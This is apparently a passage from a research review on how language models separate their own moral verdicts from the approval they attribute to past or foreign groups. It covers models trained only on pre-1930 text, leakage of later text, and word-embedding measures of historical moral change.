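No published study seems to have run this test on moral surveys, but several come close. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, adapted a psychology experiment on the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. They told four models which option they had chosen in an everyday dilemma, then asked what share of the public would agree. In one story, students vote on whether to write a paper alone or in groups. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would prefer to work alone when it was told it had chosen that option, and 40% when it was told it had chosen groups. GPT-4's estimates for that story were nearly the same whichever choice it was assigned, but each of the four models showed the effect in three of the four stories. However, the study didn't use moral choices, and it assigned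 the models their choices instead of letting them choose.

Models' errors in estimating moral survey answers go in different directions. Ramezani and Xu found that, relative to its other scores, GPT-3 rated political violence and wife-beating as more acceptable in poorer and non-Western countries than people there did. They note that a model can make this mistake even if it condemns political violence when no country is named. Such an error moves the estimate away from the model's own verdict, so it looks more like a stereotype than a failure to set that verdict aside. Mohammadi and colleagues reported only the size of errors, so their results can't show whether estimates lean toward the model's verdict or away from it.

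Daryani and colleagues found that Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units, as one would expect if the models' own liberal verdicts were influencing their estimates. But Claude, GPT and Gemini also placed countries slightly too far towards tradition, which doesn't fit that explanation. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), three models played individual American voters and gave more socially desirable answers than real voters had. One, a small Llama model, did so especially on subjects such as gay marriage and admitting refugees. Desirable answers may match the models' own verdicts, but the study didn't measure those verdicts.

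Asking a model to answer as individual voters may also introduce a bias that asking it directly for percentages would not. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) asked models for the average and ideal values of various things, then for a single example. The examples were often shifted from the model's reported average towards its reported ideal. Experimenters should therefore ask for percentages instead of adding up the answers of simulated people.

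Researchers could run a first version of the test on existing data. Ramezani and Xu have released their data and code, and their method scores each practice with and without naming a country. For models without assistant training, the score without a country is a reasonable measure of the model's own verdict. But both scores use the same endings, so a model that is more likely to produce the word "wrong" for reasons unrelated to morals would seem to lean towards its own verdict when scoring a country. Daryani and colleagues have published their four models' answers, which avoid this problem. Researchers would still have to ask those models for their own verdicts and add more moral questions to the ten on the survey.

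The analysis should also test whether American survey answers explain the model's errors. If its errors about Nigeria follow American opinion more closely than they follow the model's own verdict, the model is probably using American opinion as a default. A lean towards the verdict could also be a reasonable estimate when the model has little information about a country, so the analysis should check whether the lean persists for countries the model has plenty of information about. The most direct test would be to change a single model's verdict, for example by steering it to accept euthanasia, and then ask it again what share of Poles accept euthanasia.

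## Language models trained only on text from the past

Developers train a time-sliced model from scratch on text from before a chosen date, so it learns about right and wrong only from people who wrote before then, provided that no later text gets into the training data. By contrast, a present-day model that plays a mill owner has also been trained on what later generations wrote about mill owners.

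When Llama plays Darwin, the period's views belong to a character, and the model's usual views may persist in its hidden states. A model trained only on text from the past has the period's outlook by default. Kocur (2026), who trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 in *Wieszcz-XIX*, points out that such models have no later knowledge to suppress. Most English-speaking geologists before 1930 rejected the idea that continents move, so a model trained on their writing would probably treat the idea as false, rather than as something that people of the time denied. Similarly, if the model condemns marriage between people of different races when the prompt names no group, it is giving its own judgment.

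A model trained only on text from the past can still attribute views to others. Text up to 1930 includes accounts of Roman gladiators and American slaveholders, and a model trained on it may condemn what they did while representing them as approving of it. The question of whether the model keeps its verdict separate from their approval is the same as for a present-day model, but the two conflict on different items.

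### Talkie, TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest models of this kind in *Introducing talkie*. It was trained on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They included nothing published after 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published up to then. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, whose training text ends just before the First World War, in *A Language Model from 1913*. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoffs.

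| | Talkie | TypewriterLM | Ranke-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion | 4 billion |
| Tokens of training text | 260 billion | 54 billion | 80 billion |
| Cutoff | End of 1930 | 1913 | From 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. Talkie scores lower than the twin on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two models do about equally well on basic language and arithmetic.

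A cutoff only limits how recent the text can be. TypewriterLM's corpus begins in 1700, and most of it dates from the nineteenth century. Asked about children working in factories, this "model from 1913" might answer more like a writer of 1850, when many people still defended the practice.

### Keeping later text out

Almost everything in these corpora first appeared on paper. Developers use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn scanned pages into text, and the results can be poor. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, the travellers approach the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from OCR text as from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Newer AI systems read old pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, so the team avoided them.

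Modern text can also get into the training data through a recent editor's introduction to an old novel, or through a modern reprint that a library lists under its original date. Kocur checked nearly 4,000 scans from the Internet Archive and found 13 from a lending collection of modern editions. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of the 13. Searching for modern words helps but produces false alarms. "Stalin" appeared in the Polish press in 1914 as an ordinary surname, and a date of 1989 in an old encyclopedia was a misreading of 1289. After removing what the checks caught, Kocur estimates that 0.04% to 0.38% of the training text is still from after 1918.

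Talkie's filter missed more obvious material. An earlier, smaller version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

One way to look for leaks is to measure how much worse a model is at predicting descriptions of later events. A model that has read about the moon landing should predict a sentence about it better than a model that hasn't. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The descriptions became harder to predict after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then the difficulty levelled off. But a few leaked documents may not show up in an average like this.

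Luo and colleagues therefore also asked several time-sliced models to explain and date individual events. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 events after it. When the researchers disregarded the year, it showed some real knowledge of 0.9% of the later events, or about nine. The better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions gave both the right year and correct details for only 6.2% of events before 1914. If a model recalls so few of the events that were probably in its training text, that text could also have covered many later events without the test detecting it.

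One leak in TypewriterLM concerned the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced it to a periodical that began before 1913 and kept publishing; the library had filed every volume under the year of the first. Such misdated text contains later moral views as well as later facts. Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values would be hard to detect, because someone has to elicit particular answers and judge them.

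Later text in the training data is even harder to detect from a model's moral opinions, because every period has dissenters. If TypewriterLM's output supports votes for women, the source may be text from the 1920s or suffragists writing before 1913. Hardly any moral opinion is as easy to date as a correct account of the Civil Rights Act, which can only come from later text.

### Teaching an old model to chat

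To turn a model trained only on past text into a chatbot, developers need examples of good answers, and nearly all such examples come from present-day people or models.

Levine and colleagues first made pairs of requests and answers from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Next, they had a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's replies, and trained talkie towards those it judged better. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. A last round of training used conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

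The judge was asked to rate how well talkie followed instructions, not its moral views. But Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the process changed talkie in anachronistic ways. Afterward, the smaller version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites. If the judge's formatting preferences influenced talkie, its moral opinions could have too.

TypewriterLM's developers were stricter, allowing an answer into the training examples only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". This keeps out modern vocabulary but is less effective against modern values, because a present-day model still ranked the candidate answers by quality and may have ranked those closer to modern values higher. The vocabulary check would not prevent this, since both a Victorian author's plea for factory children and another's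 defence of the mills would pass it.

Both teams also released versions without chat training. An experimenter could give the same unfinished moral sentences to both versions of a model and see which verdicts the chat training changed. The version without chat training is the safer choice for experiments on verdicts. Using it also rules out annotators as the default group, since none have compared its answers.

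### Twelve contested practices

The most direct evidence about a time-sliced model's moral verdicts comes from Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*. They compared talkie with GPT-5.5, a present-day OpenAI model, on 12 practices:

- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and sex before marriage
- same-sex relations, and employing an openly homosexual teacher
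- interracial marriage
- the death penalty and euthanasia
- hitting children who misbehave
- police permits for buying a gun

The practices came from old opinion polls, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. In 1936, for instance, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The researchers turned this into an unfinished sentence that began with "A married woman taking a paying job" and stopped after "is". Each model supplied a one-word judgment and then a reason. The researchers kept words such as "wrong" out of the sentence so that any evaluation came from the model. Each model completed each sentence 25 times with some randomness, and the researchers generally counted the side it chose most often as its answer.

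Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve. Talkie answered that the death penalty for murder was "justifiable" because no punishment could be too severe for such a crime. It also described hitting a misbehaving child as justifiable, though its answers on this and on euthanasia were split. It described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

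That last answer is negative, but it reads as a prediction that the marriage will fail. It doesn't necessarily mean that the couple are doing anything wrong. Liga and colleagues found that the same attention heads respond to moral judgments and to lost raffles, so a probe trained on completions like this one could easily detect bad outcomes in general.

The figure of ten out of twelve also overstates how far apart the two models are. The researchers looked for contested practices, and when drawing on the General Social Survey they started with the questions on which American opinion had changed most. In 94 of 300 trial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side. The researchers then restricted it to two options, which turned many refusals into verdicts. The models differ in size and training as well as in the date of their text, so some of the disagreement may come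 from GPT-5.5's training as an assistant.

It is also unclear how much modern tuning talkie had received. One appendix refers to an instruction-tuned version, but another describes the model as having no instruction tuning. If the tuned version was used, Claude's preferences may already have affected its verdicts.

Yakura and colleagues then compared talkie's verdicts on the eight Gallup questions with the majority view in the oldest available poll on each. Five of the eight matched, or five of seven if abortion is left out because Gallup's 1962 poll asked about specific cases. Neither result is strong evidence that talkie follows the polls, since coin tosses would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time and at least five of seven about 23% of the time.

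The mismatches don't show that talkie misrepresents its period either. Gallup's polls begin in 1935, after talkie's cutoff, and the question about sex before marriage dates from 1969, by which time opinion may have shifted. Pollsters also questioned people who never published anything. Yakura and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence about the model's voice and don't claim to have tested the model against opinion in 1930.

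The study's main experiment tested people rather than models. Each of 240 participants talked with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its judgments. Before and after, they rated how much people of a century ago valued kindness and honesty on a seven-point scale. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

The verdicts from talkie do little to decide between the hypotheses about separate states, one signal and a default group. They suggest that different training text can produce different verdicts, which all three hypotheses predict. A person brought up in 1900 might have disapproved of married women working and still have known that "wrong" and "frowned upon" mean different things.

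### Speaking from one time and place

To reproduce the views of mill owners in 1830, a model has to distinguish them from the views of reformers in 1830 and of mill owners in 1900. Training it only on old text doesn't guarantee that it can. *Chronologic* tests this with 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s", and a good answer has to fit both the writer and the date.

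One question is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The context is a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu, who gave the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One of the wrong answers comes from a British government commission of 1882, which credited Macaulay. Both answers are authentic, so a model can't identify the right one just by whether it sounds old.

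The benchmark can score a model by the probability it gives to the genuine answer compared with the wrong ones. On the questions that depend most on the writer's perspective, the untuned talkie favoured the genuine answer 24.9% of the time and its modern twin 13.6%. It also led on filling gaps in period passages, with 39.5% against 18.2%. Part of this lead comes from style, because a model trained on web text gives modern wording a higher probability, which can push its score below chance.

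When models write their own answers, the ranking changes.

| Model | Fit with the given context, out of 100 | Average error in apparent date |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 32.9 | 12.6 years too late |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 79.1 years too late |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 1.9 years too early |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 4.0 years too late |

Talkie's answers tend to sound later than the date it is given, perhaps because more of its training text comes from the end of the period. The recent OpenAI models, which were trained on later text as well, produce answers that fit the right decade much more reliably. They also use the context. When the researchers paired the same questions with contexts from other questions, GPT-5.4's score for fit dropped from 68.0 to 54.3.

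Present-day models are currently better at attributing a view to a particular past group, while talkie's advantage is that it has a past outlook by default. But *Chronologic* finds that present-day models exaggerate whatever in old writing departs from today's norms, for example by making female characters too pious. If this extends to moral opinions, a model asked about mill owners would describe them as more callous than they were, and an experimenter who used its answers as labels for attributed approval would train the probe on exaggerated views.

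*Chronologic* suggests using a model's probabilities to study how manners changed. Researchers could take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book, vary the date, country and type of publication in the context, and see how the advice's probability changes. This method would also work for studying what people approved of in a given era, but no model has yet scored well enough for anyone to trust the results.

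### Whose outlook a model learns

Even a perfect model of the surviving text would leave out most people of the period. Yakura and colleagues note that few people could write and publish, and that archives kept only some of their work, so old corpora over-represent literate and well-connected people. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from a collection of digitised books from Harvard's library, while 0.07% comes from the Proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where servants and labourers gave evidence.

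Published authors were also disproportionately men. The *Chronologic* team first drew books at random, then added others to supply missing perspectives, including books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works printed in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo. The team still warns that published writing mostly records elite experience. A time-sliced model's judgments about married women's work are therefore likely to reflect husbands' views more than wives'.

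This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use talkie as a stand-in for the public of 1930, but it has some use for studying the question of separation. The default-group hypothesis is hard to test in a commercial chatbot because nobody knows which group to look for. For a time-sliced model, the obvious candidate is the people who wrote its training text, and TypewriterLM's developers have published that text for their model. Researchers could sample passages about child labour, count how many express approval, and compare the result with the model's verdict, then repeat this for dozens of other practices. If the verdict always matched the majority of passages, that would support the default-group hypothesis. A steady pattern of exceptions, such as condemning cruelties that most of the passages excuse, would need another explanation.

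*Chronologic* cites the linguist Thierry Poibeau for a different objection, that a model of texts isn't a model of the minds behind them. Some behavioural scientists hope that historical models will reproduce the mentality of past populations, but people publish what they are prepared to have others read. A mill owner's pamphlet, for example, may defend practices that troubled him in private.

The objection is a reason not to treat talkie's verdicts as what people in 1930 felt. It is a weaker objection to using talkie to study how a language model organises moral information, since that question is about the model. The model can learn the distinction only if its training text contains it, and old text does. Abolitionists and factory reformers argued for decades that practices were wrong even though respectable people approved of them.

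### Same direction, different contents?

Talkie and its modern twin offer an unusual chance to vary a model's moral judgments while keeping its design fixed. If talkie's answers condemn interracial marriage and the twin's answers accept it, do the two models represent "wrong" in the same way and only apply it to different practices?

An experimenter could train a separate verdict probe on talkie and on its twin, using practices on which both models agree, such as theft and caring for the sick. The experimenter could then test each probe on practices where the models disagree, such as contraception and divorce, using that model's own completions as the labels. If each probe predicts its own model's verdicts, then each model has a direction that predicts its verdicts beyond the practices used to find it.

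A cosine between the two directions would be meaningless, because the models learned separately and the thousandth number in talkie's hidden state doesn't correspond to the thousandth in the twin's. Reblitz-Richardson avoided this problem by comparing angles within each model, to check whether two models of different design, trained on similar text, arranged the directions for care, fairness and the other moral foundations alike. Talkie and its twin would allow the reverse comparison, since they share a design but were trained on different text.

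Another method is to run the same neutral sentences, about weather or cooking, through both models and fit a linear map from the twin's hidden states to talkie's. The experimenter could then apply talkie's probe to the twin's mapped states. If the probe's output for interracial marriage is "acceptable", which is the twin's verdict, the models would share the direction and differ only in their verdicts. If the output is "wrong", the probe is probably detecting topics that writers before 1931 condemned.

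A direction common to both models wouldn't show that verdicts are separate from approval. It could carry the approval of published authors in talkie and of people who write web pages in the twin. To separate verdict from approval, the experiment needs prompts that attribute a view, such as "Most Americans in 1930 thought that interracial marriage was". This is a discordant item for the twin, whose own verdict presumably differs, but talkie's verdict agrees with the attributed view. Talkie can serve as a control for wording. If its hidden states also change between the plain sentence and the attributed one, the change comes from words like "thought" and not from a conflict between two views.

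The two models' training text differs in more than date. The web model's text includes forum posts and product reviews, while talkie's includes patents and court decisions, so some differences between the models would reflect the type of writing rather than its date. OCR errors in talkie's training text could also make its directions weaker or noisier. An experimenter could estimate the effect of these errors by comparing how well probes for something morally neutral, such as past versus present tense, work in the two models.

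According to the project's notes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (account talkie-lm), the twin is meant for controlled comparisons of this kind. No published study appears to have made one for moral directions. *Chronologic* scored both models, but only on how well they predict period answers. Yakura and colleagues mention the twin as a closer comparison than GPT-5.5 but leave that comparison for later work. The obstacles are small, since anyone can download both models and inspect their hidden states.

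A family of models with staggered cutoffs, like Ranke-4B, could be used for a further test. How much factory owners approved of factory work in 1850 is fixed, so versions trained on text up to 1913 and up to 1946 should estimate it alike, even if their own verdicts on factory work differ. Suppose the later version's verdict is 0.4 lower, on a scale from −1 to +1, and its estimate of the owners' approval is 0.1 lower. By the formula for comparing two models' survey estimates, the lean is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, which would suggest that the model's verdict affects its estimate. The later version will also have been trained on newer histories of the factories, which could change its estimate too, so the experimenter would want to include practices that historians hardly discussed between the two dates.

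## Measuring moral change in word embeddings

TypewriterLM blends about two centuries of writing into one model, so its answers can't show when opinion about a practice changed. Word embeddings are far simpler than language models, and researchers can train a separate set on each decade's text. These sets give a rough record of how writers' approval of a practice such as slavery rose or fell between 1800 and 2000.

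### One vector per word per decade

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents one word. The vectors start out random. A small neural network is then trained to predict which words occur near each other, and training adjusts the vectors until words that appear in similar contexts have vectors pointing in similar directions. In an example from *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023), "fork" ends up near "knife" and far from "sky".

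A word embedding trained on a decade's books represents "slavery" with the same vector in every attack on slavery and every defence of it, whereas a language model computes a new hidden state for the word in every sentence.

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, built embeddings for each decade from 1800 to the 1990s. Their largest source was Google Books, which holds about 6% of all books ever published. Each vector has 300 numbers, and the network was trained using the four words on either side of each word.

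Vectors from different decades aren't directly comparable, because training starts from random values and each run can orient the vectors differently. Suppose that "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) in the 1890s, and that they are at (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) in the 1900s. The cosine between them is 0.8 in both decades, and rotating the first pair by 90 degrees counterclockwise gives the second, so the new coordinates don't reflect any change in how the words are used.

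Hamilton and colleagues therefore rotate each decade to match the next. If *W*ₜ is the table of all the vectors for decade *t*, they look for the rotation *Q* that makes this difference as small as possible:

‖*QW*ₜ − *W*ₜ₊₁‖

A rotation leaves the angles between a decade's words unchanged. Any movement that remains afterwards counts as a change in how writers used a word. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) applies this method to six centuries of Sinhala, with 210 words as anchors. The method works best if the use of most words hasn't changed, and the rotation could partly remove a drift that affected much of the vocabulary at once.

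### From seed words to a moral score

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2019), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used such embeddings to measure moral standing. They started from seed words in the Moral Foundations Dictionary, in which psychologists compiled virtue words such as "compassion" and vice words such as "brutality". Xie and colleagues added neutral words, which people rate as neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

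The average of a class's seed vectors is its centroid. The nearer a word lies to a centroid, the more probable it is that the word belongs to that class:

P(class *c*, given word *w*) = exp(−distance from *w* to *c*) ÷ (sum of exp(−distance) over all the classes)

In an invented example with two numbers per word, the virtue words "kind" and "honest" are at (0, 3) and (0, 5), so their centroid is (0, 4). The vice words "cruel" and "theft" are at (2, 0) and (4, 0), so their centroid is (3, 0). If "duelling" is at (0, 0), it is 4 units from the virtue centroid and 3 from the vice centroid. Its probability of being a vice is e⁻³ ÷ (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or 73%. If it has moved to (3, 1) a few decades later, the distances are about 4.24 and 1, and the probability rises to 96%.

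The rule will give a polarity to any word, even "turnip", so Xie and colleagues apply it in three tiers:

1. Relevance: is the word closer to the moral seed words or the neutral ones?
2. Polarity: is it closer to virtue or to vice?
3. Category: which of ten classes is it closest to, such as care, harm, fairness or cheating?

With the Google Books embeddings, the rule classified seed words correctly 84% of the time for relevance, 90% for polarity and 59% for category. Those are good scores for such a simple method, but the dictionary's words are easy to classify because they were chosen for their clear moral tone.

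The polarity scores also correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant words are. We would hope for some correlation, since people generally find kindness pleasant and cruelty unpleasant, but a score that partly measured pleasantness would produce the same figure. The correlation can't show how the method would treat cases where morality and pleasantness differ, such as a just punishment, which is unpleasant, or a stolen holiday, which may be delightful.

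### The paths of slavery and democracy

Between 1800 and 2000, "democracy" moved towards virtue and "slavery" moved towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. Any sensible method should recover both trends, so they serve better as a check on the method than as a discovery about history.

The drop also doesn't have to mean that anybody changed their mind. A decade's score, like any text-weighted estimate of an era's approval, averages over the views of people who got into print, so it would fall if opponents of slavery came to write a larger share of the books.

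Changes in the text included in Google Books can look like changes in word meaning. When Hamilton and colleagues looked for the words that had changed most since the 1900s, scientific terms dominated the list because the mix of books had changed. They switched to fiction, but "special", "cover" and "romance" rose up the list because some scanned covers carried advertisements. With the most reliable of their three methods, seven of the ten most-changed words had really changed in meaning.

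Another problem is that embeddings reflect which words occur together, not what writers claim about them. A slaveholder who writes that slavery is not cruel puts "slavery" near "cruel", just as an abolitionist would. The more fiercely people argued over a practice, the more vice words would appear near it in both sides' writing.

### When the word changes and the verdict may not

Xie and colleagues also traced "gay", the case where the method is most likely to mislead. In the nineteenth century, the word meant "cheerful" or "showy"; Hamilton and colleagues date its shift towards "homosexual" to about 1950. A curve for "gay" from 1800 to 2000 therefore moves from opinions about cheerfulness to opinions about homosexuality. It can't show what Victorians thought of same-sex relations, because they used other words for such relations.

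The same doubt applies to the words that Xie and colleagues found had changed fastest, including "propaganda", "wage" and "abortion". "Propaganda" once brought to mind Catholic missionary work, so its new moral tone came at least partly with a new meaning. "Abortion" more plausibly shows a change in moral attention, but the score still can't separate a change in what people thought from a change in how openly they argued about it.

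Words can change their tone without any change in morals. According to *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016), more than 5% of positive and negative words changed completely to the opposite sentiment over 150 years. "Lean" used to suggest weakness and now suggests fitness. "Worldly" went from sinful to sophisticated.

This affects the seed words too. In *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work, including that of Xie and colleagues, for assuming that moral words kept their meanings. In the 1800s, "discrimination" mostly meant telling things apart, such as kinds of fruit. Ramezani and colleagues found 396 words in the Moral Foundations Dictionary that had moved markedly closer to modern moral vocabulary since 1800.

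No choice of centroids fully avoids this problem. If researchers recompute the centroids for every decade, the early ones will include "discrimination" in the sense of telling things apart, as in sorting fruit. If they fix the centroids at the 1990s, as the 2024 study did, they measure how close an old word was to present-day moral language, which isn't quite the same as measuring what people approved of at the time.

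Leach and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem. For each of 84 words for people, animals and parts of nature, they computed the average cosine similarity with words of concern, such as "compassion", minus the average with words of indifference, such as "apathy". The difference grew from the 1830s to the 1990s, which they interpret as growing moral concern. But one of their concern words was "care", which has since become part of "health care" and "child care". Those phrases could bring "care" closer to words for people even if nobody felt more sympathy. Using a list of words instead of a single word reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

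*Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, describes work in which supposed laws of meaning change, such as a link between a word's frequency and its speed of change, also appeared in control conditions. A list of fast-changing moral words should therefore have its own control, for example a check that the words change more than they do when the texts are shuffled across decades.

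Researchers can at least measure several kinds of change side by side. Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, separately track a word's sentiment, emotional intensity and breadth (the variety of contexts it appears in). They suggest adding the themes of the words around it. For "gay", the themes would change completely. For "slavery", one would expect words like "plantation" and "master" to stay nearby while the moral words changed, which would be better evidence of moral change.

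### Tracing a shift to its texts

A curve of moral change doesn't show which texts caused the change. In *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change*, Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues (2021) developed a way to identify those texts and tried it on news coverage of people and countries.

They collect the articles from each month that mention, say, Bill Clinton, and keep only the sentences about him. They average the vectors of the morally relevant words in each article, apply Xie and colleagues' centroid rule, and average the results for the month. A statistical test then finds the months in which the score changed abruptly. Finally, a topic model sorts the articles into ten topics, and the researchers work out what the later score would have been without each topic in turn:

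Δ*S* = |later score without the topic − score before the change|

The topic with the smallest Δ*S* is the most likely source of the change. In an invented example, Clinton's score falls from 0.60 to 0.40 but would have fallen only to 0.57 without one topic, so that topic accounts for most of the fall. In *New York Times* articles from December 1997 to March 1998, the method picked out a topic whose main words included "lawyer", "Starr", "Lewinsky" and "Jones". A standard statistical method for finding influential articles did about as well at restoring the old score, but the articles it found had little in common, with words such as "plan", "senate" and "patience".

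Topic also mattered in a test on hand-labelled tweets, where scores that took it into account correlated with the human polarity labels at 0.81, compared with 0.64 for scores that ignored it. For example, "USA" was negative overall but more positive in tweets about an election.

Ramezani and colleagues make only "minimal claims" about what causes moral change. The Clinton case shows that a score can change without a change in people's standards. Readers presumably disapproved of adultery and lying as much in November 1997 as in February 1998, but by February they had learned something new about Clinton. Likewise, "factory" could have moved towards vice in the 1830s because reports of children's injuries reached people who had always thought it wrong to injure children.

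Removing authors would be more useful than removing topics for finding out whose approval a score contains. If the texts were sorted into mill owners' pamphlets and reformers' speeches, the same arithmetic would show how much each group contributed to the decade's score. Each group would need enough surviving text to give a stable score of its own, and mill workers probably left too little.

### Contextual models on old text

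Newer studies replace the fixed vectors with models that take the sentence into account. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) presents HistMoral, which scores more than 20,000 concepts in American English from the 1850s to the 2000s.

HistMoral learns from a word-association game, in which present-day people respond to a word such as "smoking" with whatever comes to mind. If 20 of 100 responses are moral words, 4 positive and 16 negative, then "smoking" has a relevance of 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2 and a polarity of ½ + (4 − 16) ÷ 200 = 0.44, where 0.5 is neutral. A neural network learns to predict these scores from BERT's vectors for the word in recent text and a record of which words appear next to it. The researchers then apply the network to text from older decades.

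On present-day words held back from training, HistMoral's predictions correlated with people's associations at about 0.67. Nobody collected such associations in 1850, so its scores for the past can't be tested the same way. Its scores for the 1850s estimate how people today would respond to a word if it were used as writers used it then. BERT also learned from modern text, whereas Hamilton and colleagues' embeddings for the 1850s were trained only on text from that decade. If HistMoral gave slavery a harsh score for the 1850s, the score might partly reflect twenty-first-century attitudes.

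HistMoral's polarity scores still partly reflect how pleasant a word is. They correlate at 0.445 with the sentiment of the surrounding sentences, and the researchers had reclassified virtue words that people find unpleasant, such as "war", as negative. Diseases such as cholera come out as morally negative, though hardly anyone considers them immoral. The scores do capture something besides pleasantness, because diseases still stood out from equally unpleasant words. Polarity also helped predict which side had lost a war, while sentiment did not, but the predictions were only 59% accurate.

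Even a classifier that reads whole passages can confuse a text's topic with its attitude toward that topic. *Evolution of moral expression in song lyrics* (Preniqi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) scored 377,812 songs released between 1960 and 2010. Scores for harm, cheating, subversion and degradation rose by 41 to 52%, while scores for care fell by 24%. But the classifier also counts hip-hop lyrics that condemn injustice as expressions of vice. A song against police violence could therefore get the same score as one that praises violence, and an abolitionist's pamphlet could be misread in the same way.

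### One approval per decade

Even if all of these problems were solved, and the score for "slavery" in the 1850s exactly matched the approval of everyone who wrote about it, the score would measure only era-relative approval. The embedding has one vector for "slavery" and one rule for scoring it, so it cannot provide separate scores for what slaveholders thought and whether they were right. It therefore has no discordant items, and a double dissociation is impossible.

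Scoring "slavery" in the 1990s gives a second number. The difference between the 1850s and 1990s scores is a trend that someone might try to extend into the future, but the later score still measures the approval of later writers. Treating it as the correct verdict, and the 1850s score as a mistake, requires a moral judgment that neither embedding supplies. Separate embeddings for slaveholders and abolitionists would measure each group's approval, but they wouldn't show which group was right. *The Moral Choice Machine* compares whole sentences instead of words, but it also examines each period in isolation.

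The scores could still help with experiments on language models. Opinion polls begin only in the 1930s, so for earlier periods, decade embeddings are one of the few independent checks on a model's answers about what writers approved of. They also provide a baseline for probes. Counting which words appear together was enough to separate virtue from vice 90% of the time, even though the resulting embeddings contain no moral judgment separate from their decade's approval. A probe that does equally well on a language model's hidden states, using similarly clear cases, may also be detecting only approval.

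## Extrapolating moral change across centuries

If writers' approval of slavery fell from one century to the next, someone could extrapolate the trend to guess what people will approve of in the twenty-second century. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built a collection of data, models and tests for doing this with language models. They worry about "value lock-in", in which an assistant that has learned from today's approval repeats today's moral mistakes to its users, who hold on to them for longer as a result. If chatbots had existed in 1800, they might have made slavery seem respectable to people who were starting to doubt it. The researchers propose "progress alignment" instead, which means training an assistant on how people's values have changed over time so that it can keep up with the changes or get ahead of them.

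### Eighteen models for nine centuries

The project uses 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English. Mistral-7B, a small present-day model, corrected scanning errors and translated old or foreign passages into modern English. These changes may have removed some of each period's outlook.

Qiu and colleagues then trained Llama 3 further on each century's text, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which produced 18 models. All are period-tuned, so unlike models trained from scratch on old text, they keep what Llama had already learned from modern writing. In one sample, the larger thirteenth-century model's answer about the relation between God and the king is that in many monarchies the king is "often considered to be appointed by God". The answer describes the belief from outside, as an encyclopedia would, whereas a thirteenth-century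 cleric would more likely have said that God appointed the king.

To compare the models' values, the team took 1,868 questions from existing questionnaires and sets of moral dilemmas, then expanded them to 5,104 with new wordings and scenarios. In one question, a student who has missed an assignment can accept the situation or blame a family tragedy. The questions cover 19 dimensions, such as avoiding deception, loyalty to one's group and beliefs about the nature of the universe. Each model gets one score per dimension, based on how likely it is to choose a certain kind of answer.

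The similarity between two models is the cosine between their lists of 19 numbers, which can be high even when their priorities differ. If there were only two dimensions, and one century's model scored 0.6 and 0.4 while another's scored 0.4 and 0.6, their priorities would be opposite but the cosine would still be 0.92.

### Following, predicting and influencing

Each of the three tasks moves through the centuries in order, with a period model standing in for the public.

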